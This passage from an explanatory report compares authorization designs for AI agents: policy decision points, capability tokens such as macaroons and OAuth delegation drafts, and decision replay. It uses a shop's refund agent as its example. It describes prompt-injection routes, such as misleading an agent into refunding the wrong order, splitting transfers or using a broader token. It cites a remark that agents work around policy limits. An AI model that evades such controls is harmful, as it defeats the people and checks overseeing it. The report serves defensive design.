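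When the answer is true, the PEP passes the call to the refund tool. When it is false, Tulshibagwale and Olivier's February draft requires the PEP to block the tool and return an error to the agent's MCP client. The PEP must also block the tool if it can't reach the PDP, so the design fails closed. Gazitt and colleagues assume that the PDP trusts the PEP to send correct values, because the PEP enforces the decision anyway. If a faulty PEP reported $48 for a $480 refund, the PDP would therefore apply the policy correctly to the wrong amount.

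### The Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, states more formally what such a check should guarantee. The paper proposes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification in which each agent has a passport, a signed document that lists its capabilities and limits. Uchibeke defines authorization as a function:

authorize(*T*, *P*, *Π*) → (*D*, *L*)

*T* is the tool call with its parameters and context, *P* is the passport, and *Π* is a policy pack, a versioned set of rules for one kind of action. *D* is the decision, which can be to allow, deny or escalate to a person, and *L* is a signed log entry. The function must have five properties:

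1. Determinism: the same inputs always give the same decision.
2. Completeness: every valid set of inputs gets a decision.
3. Fail-closed: an invalid, expired or suspended passport, or an unavailable policy, leads to a denial.
4. Non-bypassability: the tool call cannot run unless the decision is to allow it.
5. Auditability: every decision produces a signed log entry.

The algorithm runs its checks in order and denies the call at the first failure. It checks that the passport is active, that the passport lists the capability, that a policy pack exists for it, and that someone has verified the agent's owner thoroughly enough. Then it applies the pack's rules. Under the refund pack, a call must include an amount, a currency and a reason code, and the algorithm denies it if the amount exceeds the passport's limit or if the currency or reason isn't on the passport's list. The algorithm allows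 a call that triggers no rule, unless the passport requires human approval. Uchibeke's reference implementation does not yet escalate calls for that approval.

The rules in a pack are therefore all prohibitions. An agent without the refund capability can't make any refunds, but if an agent has it and someone forgets to write a rule, the calls that rule would have blocked go through. In the Cedar example, by contrast, a call has to meet every condition of the permission. The refund pack also doesn't require an order number, so a passport with a $50 limit would allow a $50 refund on order 1128 as well as on order 1182. The shop would have to add its own rule to match what the manager approved.

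Uchibeke argues that four of the properties follow from the algorithm, which involves no model, random sampling or outside calls. Non-bypassability also depends on the agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. The framework has to call the check before every tool runs, and the algorithm alone can't guarantee that it does.

Uchibeke's company, APort, tested OAP with a public game called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. By March 2026 it had 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions. The game has five tiers, and Uchibeke compares the first with the last, which offered a $5,000 prize:

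| | Tier 1 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Any merchant, high limits | No capabilities, $0 limit |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

Seven of the Tier 1 successes came before the engine was fully connected, so there were more successes than decisions. The model alone stopped 202 of the Tier 1 attacks, about a quarter, by never requesting a transfer. The engine denied only five more, because almost none of the requests violated its permissive policy.

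The zero in Tier 5 is less impressive than it looks. An agent with no capabilities fails the algorithm's second check whatever it asks for, so a program that simply refused everything would have scored the same. The result does show that in 879 attempts nobody got a transfer past the check, which is some evidence for non-bypassability. It can't show whether a policy can tell a proper transfer from an improper one, and Uchibeke gives no figure for legitimate transfers that the engine refused. (The paper's discussion of limitations describes Tier 5 differently, as allowing transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If that is right, the zero means more.)

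Uchibeke also acknowledges that players chose their own tiers and mostly tried persuasion rather than attacks on the software. Uchibeke discloses being the founder of APort. The paper cites another deterministic engine, PCAS, which raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models. That figure is more useful to a shop that wants its agent to complete tasks.

### Policy engines on agent platforms

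AWS sells a policy engine as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Customers have been able to use the engine in production since March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway acts as the PEP, intercepting the agent's tool calls, and a Cedar engine evaluates each one. In AWS's tutorial, the developer attaches an engine to a gateway in front of a refund tool much like the shop's.

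Customers can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service turns an English description into candidate policies, checks them against the tool's definition, and looks for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The decision on each call is still deterministic, so a mistranslated rule will give the same wrong answer every time.

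AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example of such a slip. Its stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar policy below it has the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. An automated check may well miss this because both versions are sensible rules, so someone has to test the policy with a $500 refund.

Other platforms let developers attach an engine. Uchibeke lists working OAP connections for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and OpenClaw, which can all run a check before a tool call. Google's Agent Development Kit has similar hooks, but Uchibeke describes it as screening calls with a small language model, which an attacker can also manipulate. If a platform is said to "check every action", buyers should therefore ask whether it uses fixed rules or a second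 model.

### Denial as feedback

In *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, Windley argues for deciding at each step whether an agent may act, starting from the difference between standing and delegated authority. A role gives a person standing authority, which works because employers trust people in roles to use judgment. Windley argues that an agent should instead have delegated authority, which depends on why it is acting and ends when that purpose no longer applies. A decision made at the start can't account for a plan the agent hasn't made yet.

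The argument for deciding on each call is strongest for long tasks. If an agent spends a day on the refund queue, complaints close and payments change while it works, and a fresh decision on each refund takes those changes into account. For a single refund within four hours, a per-call decision adds protection only if something relevant changes in that time, as it did with the reversed payment.

Windley also wants the agent to learn why a call failed. In a demonstration on HackerNoon, Windley put a PEP into OpenClaw's loop, with Cedar making the decisions. When Cedar denies an action, the agent receives a structured result with the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed. The demonstration shows that the design works with existing software, but Windley did not measure whether this feedback improves agents' behavior.

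Agents may respond better to a denial that includes a reason. Suppose an agent can refund up to $50 and asks to refund the full $65 price of a kettle. If the answer is only "denied", the agent has to guess why, and it may try again or look for another tool that moves money. Nick Davis of the identity company Okta, quoted by the OpenID Foundation (2026), says that an agent that hits a policy boundary today "works around it in increasingly complex ways". If the policy decision point tells the agent that $65 is above the limit, the agent can offer the customer $50 or ask the manager to approve more.

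McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, a working group draft, sets out a standard way to ask. The PDP still denies the call, but it marks the denial as one that somebody could resolve:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_5521",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-15T15:20:00Z"
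    }
  }
}
```

The PEP submits a request for approval and receives a handle it can use to check progress minutes or days later. Once the manager approves, the PEP queries the PDP again. Approval alone doesn't permit the refund, so the PDP still returns a denial if the bank has reversed the payment in the meantime.

The `evaluation_id` ties the approval to the call that the PDP denied, but by default the approval covers only that call's subject, action and resource. The refund amount is part of the request's context, so the PDP has to mark it as relevant to the approval. Otherwise the manager's approval of a $65 refund would also match a $650 refund.

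Feedback also helps an attacker. Gazitt and colleagues warn that someone could work out a PDP's policies by sending it many requests, and they recommend that the PDP authenticate the PEP. Authentication doesn't help when a misled agent sends its calls through a genuine PEP. If each denial states the exact limit, an attacker can inject instructions to request that amount on every order. Revealing the $50 limit does the shop little harm, because the manager's instruction to the agent already includes it. Revealing the rules that flag an account for fraud would be unwise, and the PDP can leave them out of the reason it gives users because administrators receive a separate one.

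### Missing facts and sequences of calls

A PDP can use only the facts that it receives or looks up, and a mapping can leave out a fact that a policy needs. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier's February draft, the mapping for an example funds-transfer tool labels a transfer "high" if the amount is over 10,000 and "standard" otherwise, but doesn't pass on the amount itself. No policy could use that request to enforce a limit of 5,000.

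Purpose is harder to supply than an amount. The customer-lookup example takes the case number from the tool's arguments, which the model fills in, so a misled agent can cite a genuine case for an unrelated action. Taking the task from the token prevents this, but the token shows only which task the agent was assigned. Instructions injected through an email can still make an agent properly assigned to case-311 refund the wrong amount within its limit. Windley's principle that authority should depend on why the agent is acting is therefore only partly enforceable, because the PDP can check a purpose label but not the model's actual reasons.

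Ordinary facts are easier to verify. The shop can have the PDP read them directly from the order database instead of relying on what the agent reports, and refuse the call when a required field is missing. For events outside the database, such as a suspended account, Olivier suggests combining AuthZEN with Shared Signals, a standard that services use to notify one another of security events.

The other weakness is that the PDP evaluates each call separately. If forty orders have open complaints and a manager has approved up to $50 on each, an agent can refund $50 on all forty, paying out $2,000, with every call within the rules. Sending the forty requests together doesn't help, because the Authorization API treats the requests in a batch as independent. Uchibeke describes the same problem with transfers that an attacker splits into small amounts. OAP's example passport lists a daily cap of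 $25,000, but the rules can use only their inputs, so another component has to keep the running total.

Windley criticizes older systems for checking whether a request is allowed instead of whether a course of action is still appropriate. A PDP that receives only the current call has the same limitation, no matter how often the PEP consults it. To judge the course of action, it needs a summary of what the agent has already done, such as a total of the day's refunds or a flag that the agent has read customer records. The shop could then forbid refunds once the total reaches $500, or forbid emails to outside addresses once the flag is set. Uchibeke plans similar policies for the next version of OAP that keep a total for each agent over a sliding time window.

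Such rules catch only the sequences that someone thought of. Like rules for single calls, they can also block legitimate actions. A rule strict enough to stop every leak of customer data would also stop the agent from emailing a customer about their own order. The shop can make an exception for the address on the order, but the PDP then has to look up that address.

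## How does a scoped capability token carry permission?

To decide on a refund request, a PDP has to look up the manager's approval in the order database. If the agent has a capability token, the token contains that approval, and the PEP checks each call against the token's terms.

### A name and a right in one object

Niyikiza (2026) traces capabilities to Dennis and Van Horn (1966) in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*. A capability combines a name and a right, like a cinema ticket that names a seat and entitles whoever holds it to sit there.

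Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy because it took a file name from a user and used its own licence to write to that file. An agent with a standing payment key can likewise take an order number from a customer's email and use its general right to make refunds on that order. If the agent holds only a capability to refund order 1182, it can't refund order 1128, even if that number appears in the email.

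Not every signed token is a capability, which both identifies a specific resource and grants permission to act on it. A token that permits only "refunds" doesn't specify an order, so the agent chooses the order separately. Other tokens only identify the agent, and the refund service has to look up what that agent may do.

In a tool call, the agent still passes the order number, "1182", as an argument, and the policy enforcement point (PEP) checks that it matches the token. This works as well as a true capability if the token covers only one order. If the token covers several, an attacker can steer the agent among them, so someone has to narrow the token before giving it to an agent that reads customers' emails.

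### Macaroons

The usual way to get a narrower token is to ask the issuer for one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It has four ingredients:

- The root key is a secret that only the issuing service knows.
- The identifier is a public label that tells the service which root key to use.
- Caveats are conditions that a call must meet.
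- The tag is a short value that ties the identifier and the caveats to the root key.

The tag comes from HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Only someone with the key can compute the result. Each step uses the previous tag as the key for the next message:

tag 0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)

tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "order = 1182")

tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "amount_usd <= 50")

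tag 3 = HMAC(tag 2, "time < 18:00")

Suppose the refund service has given the manager's approval tool a general refund macaroon, which contains the identifier and tag 0 but no caveats. When the manager approves the refund at 14:02, the tool adds the three caveats and gives the agent the new macaroon, which contains the identifier, the caveats and tag 3, but none of the earlier tags.

The toy function from the chain of stored records can show how this works, if the calculation starts from a secret root key instead of 0:

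tag = (7 × previous tag + 3 × message) mod 101

With a root key of 58 and an identifier of 7, the tool and the service get these values:

| Message | Number | Previous value | New tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 7 | 58 (root key) | 23 |
| Order | 1182 | 23 | 71 |
| Limit in dollars | 50 | 71 | 41 |
| Deadline (hour) | 18 | 41 | 38 |

The agent presents the four messages and the tag 38 with its call. The refund service then does the following:

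1. It uses the identifier to find the root key.
2. It recomputes the tags and compares the last one with the tag that the agent presented.
3. It tests every caveat against the call and refuses the refund if any caveat is false.

If the agent changes the limit from 50 to 500, the service computes the tag as 95 instead of 38 and refuses. But the agent can add a caveat, because that requires only the tag 38. To limit another agent to $48, it computes 7 × 38 + 3 × 48 = 410, takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 6, and passes on the longer list with the tag 6.

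The second agent can't remove the $48 caveat, because it would have to present the tag 38 and has only 6. It could work backwards from 6 to 38 with some arithmetic if the tags came from the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with HMAC. The second agent could add a caveat that allows $500, but this wouldn't raise the limit, because the call must satisfy all the caveats and $48 is still the lowest.

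The protection applies only to holders who never had an earlier tag. The approval tool still has the general macaroon and can refund any order. If the shop gave that macaroon to the support agent and asked the agent to restrict itself, an attacker who misled the agent could have it use the original macaroon.

Services also need to restrict what a caveat can express. Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, warns that a caveat language is unsafe if it can express "allow X" as well as "deny unless X", because a holder could then add a caveat that expands what the token permits.

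Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation was the third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. Suppose the approval tool requires the fraud team's service to clear order 1182. The tool picks a fresh secret key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat. The fraud service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition to check. The refund service can decrypt the other because the tool encrypted it with the macaroon's current tag, which the refund service can recompute.

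The agent sends the caveat to the fraud service, which checks the order and returns a second macaroon built on the fresh key. The agent's software uses another hash to bind the second macaroon to the first, so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the second one elsewhere. It then presents both to the refund service. The two services never have to contact each other. The fraud service can also make its macaroon expire within seconds, so the refund service gets the result of a recent check, which the original macaroon could not contain.

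López-Alt (2013) formally analyzed the security of macaroons in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt proved three versions of the design secure, and that the proofs revealed that the encryption used in third-party caveats must also detect tampering. Madden (2024) likes macaroons but lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

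### Checking a token without the root key

The refund service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and anyone with that key can create a macaroon for any refund. If the shop puts a separate gateway in front of the service as its PEP, the gateway must either hold the root key or ask the refund service to check each macaroon. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, gives this as a reason to look for another design.

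Public-key signatures solve the problem, as Birgisson and colleagues outline. The issuer signs the first part of the token, which names a public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder signs another part that names a new public key, and gives the next holder its private key. A PEP with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain but can't create tokens.

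Biscuit, an open token format from the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures and lets a holder narrow a token's permissions offline. Its conditions are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic programming language, so they can express complex rules, but the policy enforcement point (PEP) needs a logic engine to evaluate them. Niyikiza's draft instead has a fixed list of constraint types, such as an exact value or a range, which a PEP can check by direct comparison.

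Birgisson and colleagues preferred HMAC for its speed. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. The public-key design also needs a new key pair whenever a holder passes a token on, and generating an RSA pair took 54 milliseconds. Speed is now a weaker reason to prefer HMAC, because newer schemes such as Ed25519, which Niyikiza's draft requires, generate keys much faster. For a shop that makes a few refunds a minute, being able to verify tokens at a gateway probably matters more than speed.

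### The OAuth route

Many shops already have an OAuth authorization server, and four parts of the standard determine how closely its tokens can resemble capabilities.

The first part, scope, is a list of plain strings in basic OAuth, such as `refunds` or `orders.read`. The shop could invent a string like `refund:1182:50`, but it would need a new one for each approval, and every service would have to interpret these strings the same way.

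Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replace the strings with structured objects. The manager's approval might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "order_refund",
    "locations": ["https://refunds.shop.example"],
    "actions": ["refund.issue"],
    "order": 1182,
    "max_amount_usd": 50
  }]
}
```

The token's expiry time enforces the 18:00 deadline. The RFC 9396 authorization details object can be as narrow as the macaroon, but the authorization server has to be able to interpret it. A general-purpose server has no information about whether order 1182 exists or what refund limit is sensible, so the shop must add that information to the server or connect it to a system that has it. RFC 9396 also provides no way for a holder to produce a narrower token.

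Token exchange (RFC 8693) fills that gap by going back to the authorization server. A client presents its token and asks for another one, possibly with less authority, and the server decides. The new token can have an `act` claim that names the agent now acting and, nested inside, the agents that acted before it:

```json
{
  "sub": "manager-04",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-worker",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
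  }
}
```

Here a refund worker acts for the manager after the support agent passed the task on. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, note that the claim identifies each actor but omits the limits that applied at each step. The authorization server writes the claim without a signature from the agent that delegated the task. An auditor can therefore see that the support agent was involved, but not that it capped the refund at $48. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that OAuth has no consistent way to represent such actors across its token types.

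The fourth part addresses theft. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. This is a particular problem for agents. Niyikiza notes that tokens can pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can read them. A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a specific private key.

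DPoP (RFC 9449) is one way to keep a stolen token from being used. The authorization server ties the token to the client's public key, and the client signs a fresh proof for every request with the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. The private key has to stay in the agent's software, out of the model's context, or an injected instruction could make the model reveal it too.

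Sender constraint doesn't protect against a misled agent, because the agent's software will sign a proof for any call the model generates. A DPoP proof covers the web address and HTTP method but not the tool's arguments, so a server can't use it to distinguish a $48 refund from a $480 one at the same address. Any limit on the refund amount therefore has to come from the token itself.

### From a supervising agent to a worker

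Niyikiza's draft puts tool permissions in the structured objects defined by RFC 9396, ties every token to its holder's key, and lets the holder narrow the token's permissions offline. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which has built a reference implementation.

Suppose the support agent supervises a worker that only issues refunds. At 14:05 the support agent sends its public key to the authorization server and receives the first token. At 15:00 it decides to refund $48, writes a narrower token for the worker and signs it, without contacting the authorization server again.

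| | Support agent's token | Worker's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Authorization server | Support agent |
| Tied to the key of | Support agent | Worker |
| Tools | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
| Order to refund | Exactly 1182 | Exactly 1182 |
| Amount in dollars | 0 to 50 | Exactly 48 |
| Expires | 18:00 | 15:05 |
| Delegation depth | 0, with a maximum of 1 | 1, with a maximum of 1 |
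| Hash of parent token | None | Hash of the support agent's token |

The worker sends the refund call with both tokens and a signed proof that names the tool and all its arguments. The PEP checks the first token against the authorization server's public key, and the second against the key named in the first. It confirms that the second token is no broader than the first and lasts no longer. Then it checks that the worker's token allows the call, and that the proof matches the call and is recent, with a recommended tolerance of 30 seconds.

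If the worker asks for $50, the PEP refuses, even though the support agent could have made that refund. If the worker writes itself a token for $500, the chain fails verification because its depth is already at the maximum and the amount exceeds the parent's. Without the hash, someone could present the worker's token under the wrong parent token if the support agent held two similar ones from different approvals. The records would then attribute the refund to an unrelated approval.

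Soon after Niyikiza posted the draft, Neil Madden asked on the OAuth mailing list why it didn't use macaroons. A holder who adds a caveat to a macaroon passes it on without the previous tag, but in Niyikiza's design the worker receives a complete copy of the support agent's token. Madden asked what stopped the worker from using that copy. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the worker would also need the support agent's private key. That answers the objection unless the agents share keys. If both run in one process and can read the same key file, the worker can use the broader token.

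Under the draft's strict narrowing check, if a parent token limits the order and the amount, its child must limit the same two arguments. The PEP also rejects any call with an argument that the token doesn't mention. In Coetzee's design, a child token can omit a limit, and the PEP applies the one from the nearest ancestor that has it. Both rules prevent an agent from escaping the $50 limit by leaving it out. Niyikiza describes the narrowing check as the novel part of the design and its formal verification as unfinished, although a search of small cases, with up to eight constraints and eight values, found no counterexample.

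Designers also disagree about whether a permission can be passed on unchanged. Niyikiza allows a child token to have the same authority as its parent, which is useful when one process passes a task to another. *The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) requires every delegated token to be strictly narrower than its parent. Under that rule, the support agent couldn't pass on its $50 refund permission without narrowing it. Williams has a patent application pending on the framework behind the token, which a shop would want to look into before adopting it.

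Narrowing rules don't ensure that the supervising agent chooses well. If the support agent's token covered forty orders, instructions injected into an email could make the agent create a valid token for the wrong order. Niyikiza recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, which limits what an attacker gains by compromising the planner. For the refund, the first narrowing matters most because the authorization server does it before any agent has read the customer's email.

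### Tokens for one transaction

Coetzee's draft goes further and ties the last token in the chain to one exact call. The agent declares the tool, the arguments and the target, and the issuer puts a hash of this declaration in a token that lasts for seconds. The PEP hashes the actual call in the same way and refuses the call if the two hashes differ. If an injection changes 1182 to 1128 after the agent has received the token, the hashes won't match.

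If the injection works before the agent declares its action, the agent will declare the attacker's refund and get a token for it, if the broader tokens in the chain allow it. Coetzee accepts that the hash can't show whether the declared action was wise. The issuer and the PEP must also write the call in the same canonical form before hashing it, and Coetzee describes a mismatch as a full authorization bypass. The draft therefore rejects anything ambiguous. For instance, an amount of 48.50 has to be text, because different programs may write the same decimal number differently.

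*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a different tool with a similar name. When a request enters a company's systems, a central token service issues a signed token that records the user, the purpose and chosen details of the request, such as an order number. Each internal service passes the same token to the next, so a compromised service in the middle can't alter those details unnoticed. The holder doesn't narrow this token. Every trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls, must have exactly one such token service. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the design to agents by having the service replace the token.

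Transaction Tokens allows the token service to issue a token that outlasts the one the client presented, if the service's policy permits it. This matters for the refund's deadline, because an access token that expires at 18:00 could lead to a transaction token that still works at 18:01. Niyikiza and Coetzee both forbid a child token to outlast its parent.

### Where the drafts stand

None of these designs is a finished standard. Most are individual drafts, like the Mission draft, and lapse after six months unless someone renews them:

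| Draft | Purpose | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Carry a request's context through internal services | Working group draft, version 11 of 30 July 2026; awaiting its write-up in August |
| Niyikiza | Let holders narrow tokens offline | Individual draft of 15 June 2026; expires 17 December |
| Coetzee | Tie a token to one exact call | Individual, experimental draft of July 2026; expires 20 January 2027 |
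| Asor | Narrow tokens offline with existing OAuth formats | Individual draft of August 2026; expires 28 February 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | Record the limits at each hand-over | Individual draft of 6 June 2026; expires 8 December |
| Raut | Adapt transaction tokens to agents | Individual draft of May 2026; expiry date 23 November |

The OAuth working group has had trouble keeping up with new drafts. According to the minutes of its June meeting (IETF, 2026), there were 32 relevant drafts in six months, seven of them on delegation. Participants asked whether to combine those seven or whether it was too early. Asor already intends to converge with Niyikiza's and Coetzee's drafts.

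*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. This is the safer choice for an organization that has to choose now, because RFC 9396, token exchange and DPoP are published standards, and calling the authorization server at each hand-over adds little overhead when only two agents are involved. Narrowing a token offline, without that call, becomes more valuable when the chain of agents is long or the agents belong to different companies.

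### Do tokens work without a central service?

Designers often promote capability tokens as a way to avoid a central service, and checking signatures does not require one. In Niyikiza's design, a PEP needs only the tokens, the proof, a clock and the issuer's public key, so it can keep verifying refunds while the authorization server is down. The agent has to contact that server only once, to get the first token.

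The token alone cannot limit how many times it is used. If the shop runs its refund service on two machines, a retry could send the worker's call to both. Each machine would find a valid chain and a valid proof, but nothing in the token would show that the other had already paid the refund. For payments and other irreversible actions, Niyikiza therefore requires PEPs to record the proofs they have accepted, and the two machines would have to share that record.

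Even a shared memory of proofs detects only copied proofs. The worker can still sign a new proof and use the same token to refund another $48, because the draft doesn't restrict how often a holder makes an authorized call. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), a draft that expired in August, lets a token include a limit such as 50 requests an hour. The service receiving the requests still has to count them, and it counts per token, so an agent that obtains a second token gets a new quota. To limit the agent to one refund, the shop needs to count refunds against the manager's approval.

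Revoking a token before it expires also requires something outside the token. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft and describes this as an inherent drawback of offline verification. Coetzee's tokens can refer to a published list of revoked tokens. The PEP reads a local copy of the list, so it doesn't have to contact another service during the call, but some service must publish the list and the PEP must keep fetching it.

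The refund service can delete a macaroon's root key, which immediately disables every macaroon made from that key. If the approval tool derives all its approvals from one general macaroon, cancelling the refund on order 1182 this way would cancel all the others too. Separate root keys would avoid that, but the tool would then have to contact the refund service for every approval, which macaroons were meant to make unnecessary.

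A token for reading order 1182 doesn't need most of this, because reading an order twice does no harm and the shop may tolerate a few minutes of access after a cancellation. For every refund, the shop has to check the shared count before sending the money anyway, so it can store the manager's cancellation in the same place with little extra work.

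## Can a past decision be reproduced and checked?

A grant record, a PDP or a capability token can each let the agent refund $48 on order 1182 at 15:00 on 15 October. If an auditor asks about that refund in March, the shop can reproduce the decision only if it has kept everything the decision depended on. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, writes an authorization decision as a function of three inputs:

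*d* = f(*A*, *P*, *S*)

*A* is the action, *P* is the policy, and *S* is the state, meaning the facts that the policy uses. For the refund, they look like this:

| Input | Value at 15:00 on 15 October |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $48 on order 1182, by the support agent, for case-311 |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 17 |
| State | Limit $50, deadline 18:00, `refunded` false, `payment_reversed` false, time 15:00 |

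The auditor can replay the decision if f is deterministic and all three inputs can be recovered as they were at 15:00. The shop can store each input in the log, or it can log a version number or hash and keep the input elsewhere.

The state is the easiest input to lose, because the refund changes it. Once the money goes out, the shop sets `refunded` to true, and its policy forbids refunds on orders with that flag. If the auditor reruns the October request under the October policy but with the order data from March, the PDP denies it, and a properly authorized refund looks like a violation. The shop therefore has to save the facts as the PDP read them, including the time.

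He and Yu point out that a replay only has to reconstruct the state that matters for the authorization, not the whole outside world. *Proof of Execution* (2026) divides the inputs to a decision into three classes. A replay can recompute anything deterministic, such as whether 48 is at most 50, and it can read saved copies of facts like the order data. It can't recover a variable input that nobody saved, such as a fraud score that an outside service returned at 15:00.

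### How Faramesh records and replays a decision

Faramesh is an authorization layer for agents, published in January 2026, which combines a PDP and a PEP with records designed for replay. It would handle the refund like this:

1. It converts the agent's tool call into a canonical action with a fixed set of fields, including the actor, the operation, the resource and the parameters. It discards the model's explanation of why it wants the refund, and then hashes the result.
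2. It evaluates the canonical action against the policy and the state, and answers permit, defer or deny. "Defer" means that the action has to wait, for example for a manager.
3. It appends a decision record to a hash-chained log.
4. If the answer is permit, it issues a signed approval for that action's hash. The refund tool must refuse any call without one.
5. For a replay, it uses the record to find the action, policy and state, and evaluates them again without running the tool.

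The decision record is short:

```json
{
  "seq": 2041,
  "action_hash": "sha-256:6b0e...",
  "policy_version": "refund-policy:v17",
  "state_hash": "sha-256:c41d...",
  "decision": "PERMIT",
  "time": "2026-10-15T15:00:00Z",
  "previous_hash": "sha-256:90fa..."
}
```

Canonical actions are necessary because a model may request the same refund in several ways. It can change the order of the arguments, leave out a default value, or use a different tool that does the same thing. In Fatmi's example, `prod` and `production` have to become the same value. Somebody has to maintain the list of equivalents, and if an entry is missing, two calls with the same effect get different hashes and possibly different decisions.

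Fatmi recommends that the evaluator make no network calls. Outside facts, including a manager's approval, become part of the state before the evaluation starts. This keeps f deterministic even when a human is involved, because the human's answer is a recorded input.

Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 workstation. In the determinism test, all 10,000 runs produced the same hash. In a separate test, randomized agent outputs that mapped to the same canonical action always got the same decision. These results are reassuring but expected, because a function with no randomness should give the same answer each time, and Fatmi chose the variations that the canonicalizer had to handle. A stronger test would use variations from agents that Fatmi hadn't seen.

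The bypass tests measured whether tools would run without a valid approval. None did in 10,000 direct calls, 10,000 calls through a different software library, 10,000 attempts to reuse an old approval for a new action, or 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy. However, Fatmi built the test tools to reject such calls, unlike a payment service that accepts a standing key.

The paper also reports coverage of 0.9987 with bypass attempts switched on, which is hard to reconcile with those zeros. It defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval, so about 13 in every 10,000 attempts did so. Fatmi attributes the gap to probes that the test program injected, but that doesn't explain why the probes would count as executions. Fatmi also built the system and tested it on a single machine. The results show that the design can work, but an organization would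 want to repeat the tests on its own tools.

### Is a hash of the state enough?

The Faramesh record stores only a hash of the state, so replaying a decision requires looking up the data behind the hash. Fatmi defines replay this way, but also claims that it needs "no external data beyond the record itself". That claim is incorrect because nobody can compute the order data from its hash. If the shop deletes the data, the auditor can't rerun the decision.

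If someone produces what they say is the October order data, the auditor can still hash it and check that the result matches the recorded hash. When the state is tiny, the auditor can also find it by hashing every possibility. For example, two true-or-false flags and a whole-dollar limit between $0 and $500 allow only 4 × 501 = 2,004 combinations, which a computer can hash in an instant. But Fatmi's default test state is 64 kilobytes, which is far too large to guess.

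The shop should also keep every policy version it has ever used and log a hash of the policy text alongside the version number. Otherwise, if someone corrects a typo in version 17 without changing the number, the auditor will replay a policy that was not in force at 15:00. The shop should log the version of the policy engine too, because an upgrade could change how the engine treats a missing field, for example, which would change f in the formula.

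### Seven meanings of "replay"

Many agent platforms advertise replay, and they don't all mean decision replay. Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, separates seven claims that the word can cover. The examples here apply them to the refund:

| Assertion | What must match | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file | The log is identical to the one saved in October |
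| Trace | The events and their order | Approval, request, answer and payment appear in the same order |
| Projection | The state computed from the events | Adding up the entries gives an order with $48 refunded |
| Path | The model, tool and action steps | The agent looks up the order and then requests the refund |
| Decision | The conclusion | The answer is again Allow |
| Execution | A rerun of the code without live calls | The software reads the saved payment confirmation and pays nothing |
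| Environment | The outside world | The customer's bank account really received $48 |

An auditor checking whether the shop authorized the refund properly needs the decision to match. Nakajima uses that term for the conclusion of an agent's whole task, but here it naturally applies to an allow or deny answer. The other claims don't guarantee a matching decision. A platform can rebuild the final state of order 1182 perfectly from its log without having saved the policy that allowed the refund.

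Nakajima tested some of these distinctions on 5,540 public logs from ActiveGraph, a runtime that computes an agent's state from a log of events. A developer can cut such a log at any point, keep the part before the cut, and start a new branch from there. A log with *n* events has *n* + 1 possible cuts, which makes 317,296 cuts for the 311,756 events in the collection. Nakajima checked each cut against three claims:

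| Claim | Sound | Conditional | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kept part gives the right state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent can continue from the cut | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| The outside world is as if the discarded part never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

Rebuilding the state worked at every cut, but continuing from that state did not always work. The 36,251 unsound cuts fall between a request to a model and its response, where the log doesn't show whether the request succeeded, failed or is still running. If the request were for a refund, an agent that continued might pay the customer again. The 120,969 conditional cuts come after a completed request, and the agent can continue only if the software reuses the recorded response instead of making the request again.

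The last row matters for "rewinding" an agent. Cutting the log back to a point before the refund removes the record of the payment, but the customer still has the money.

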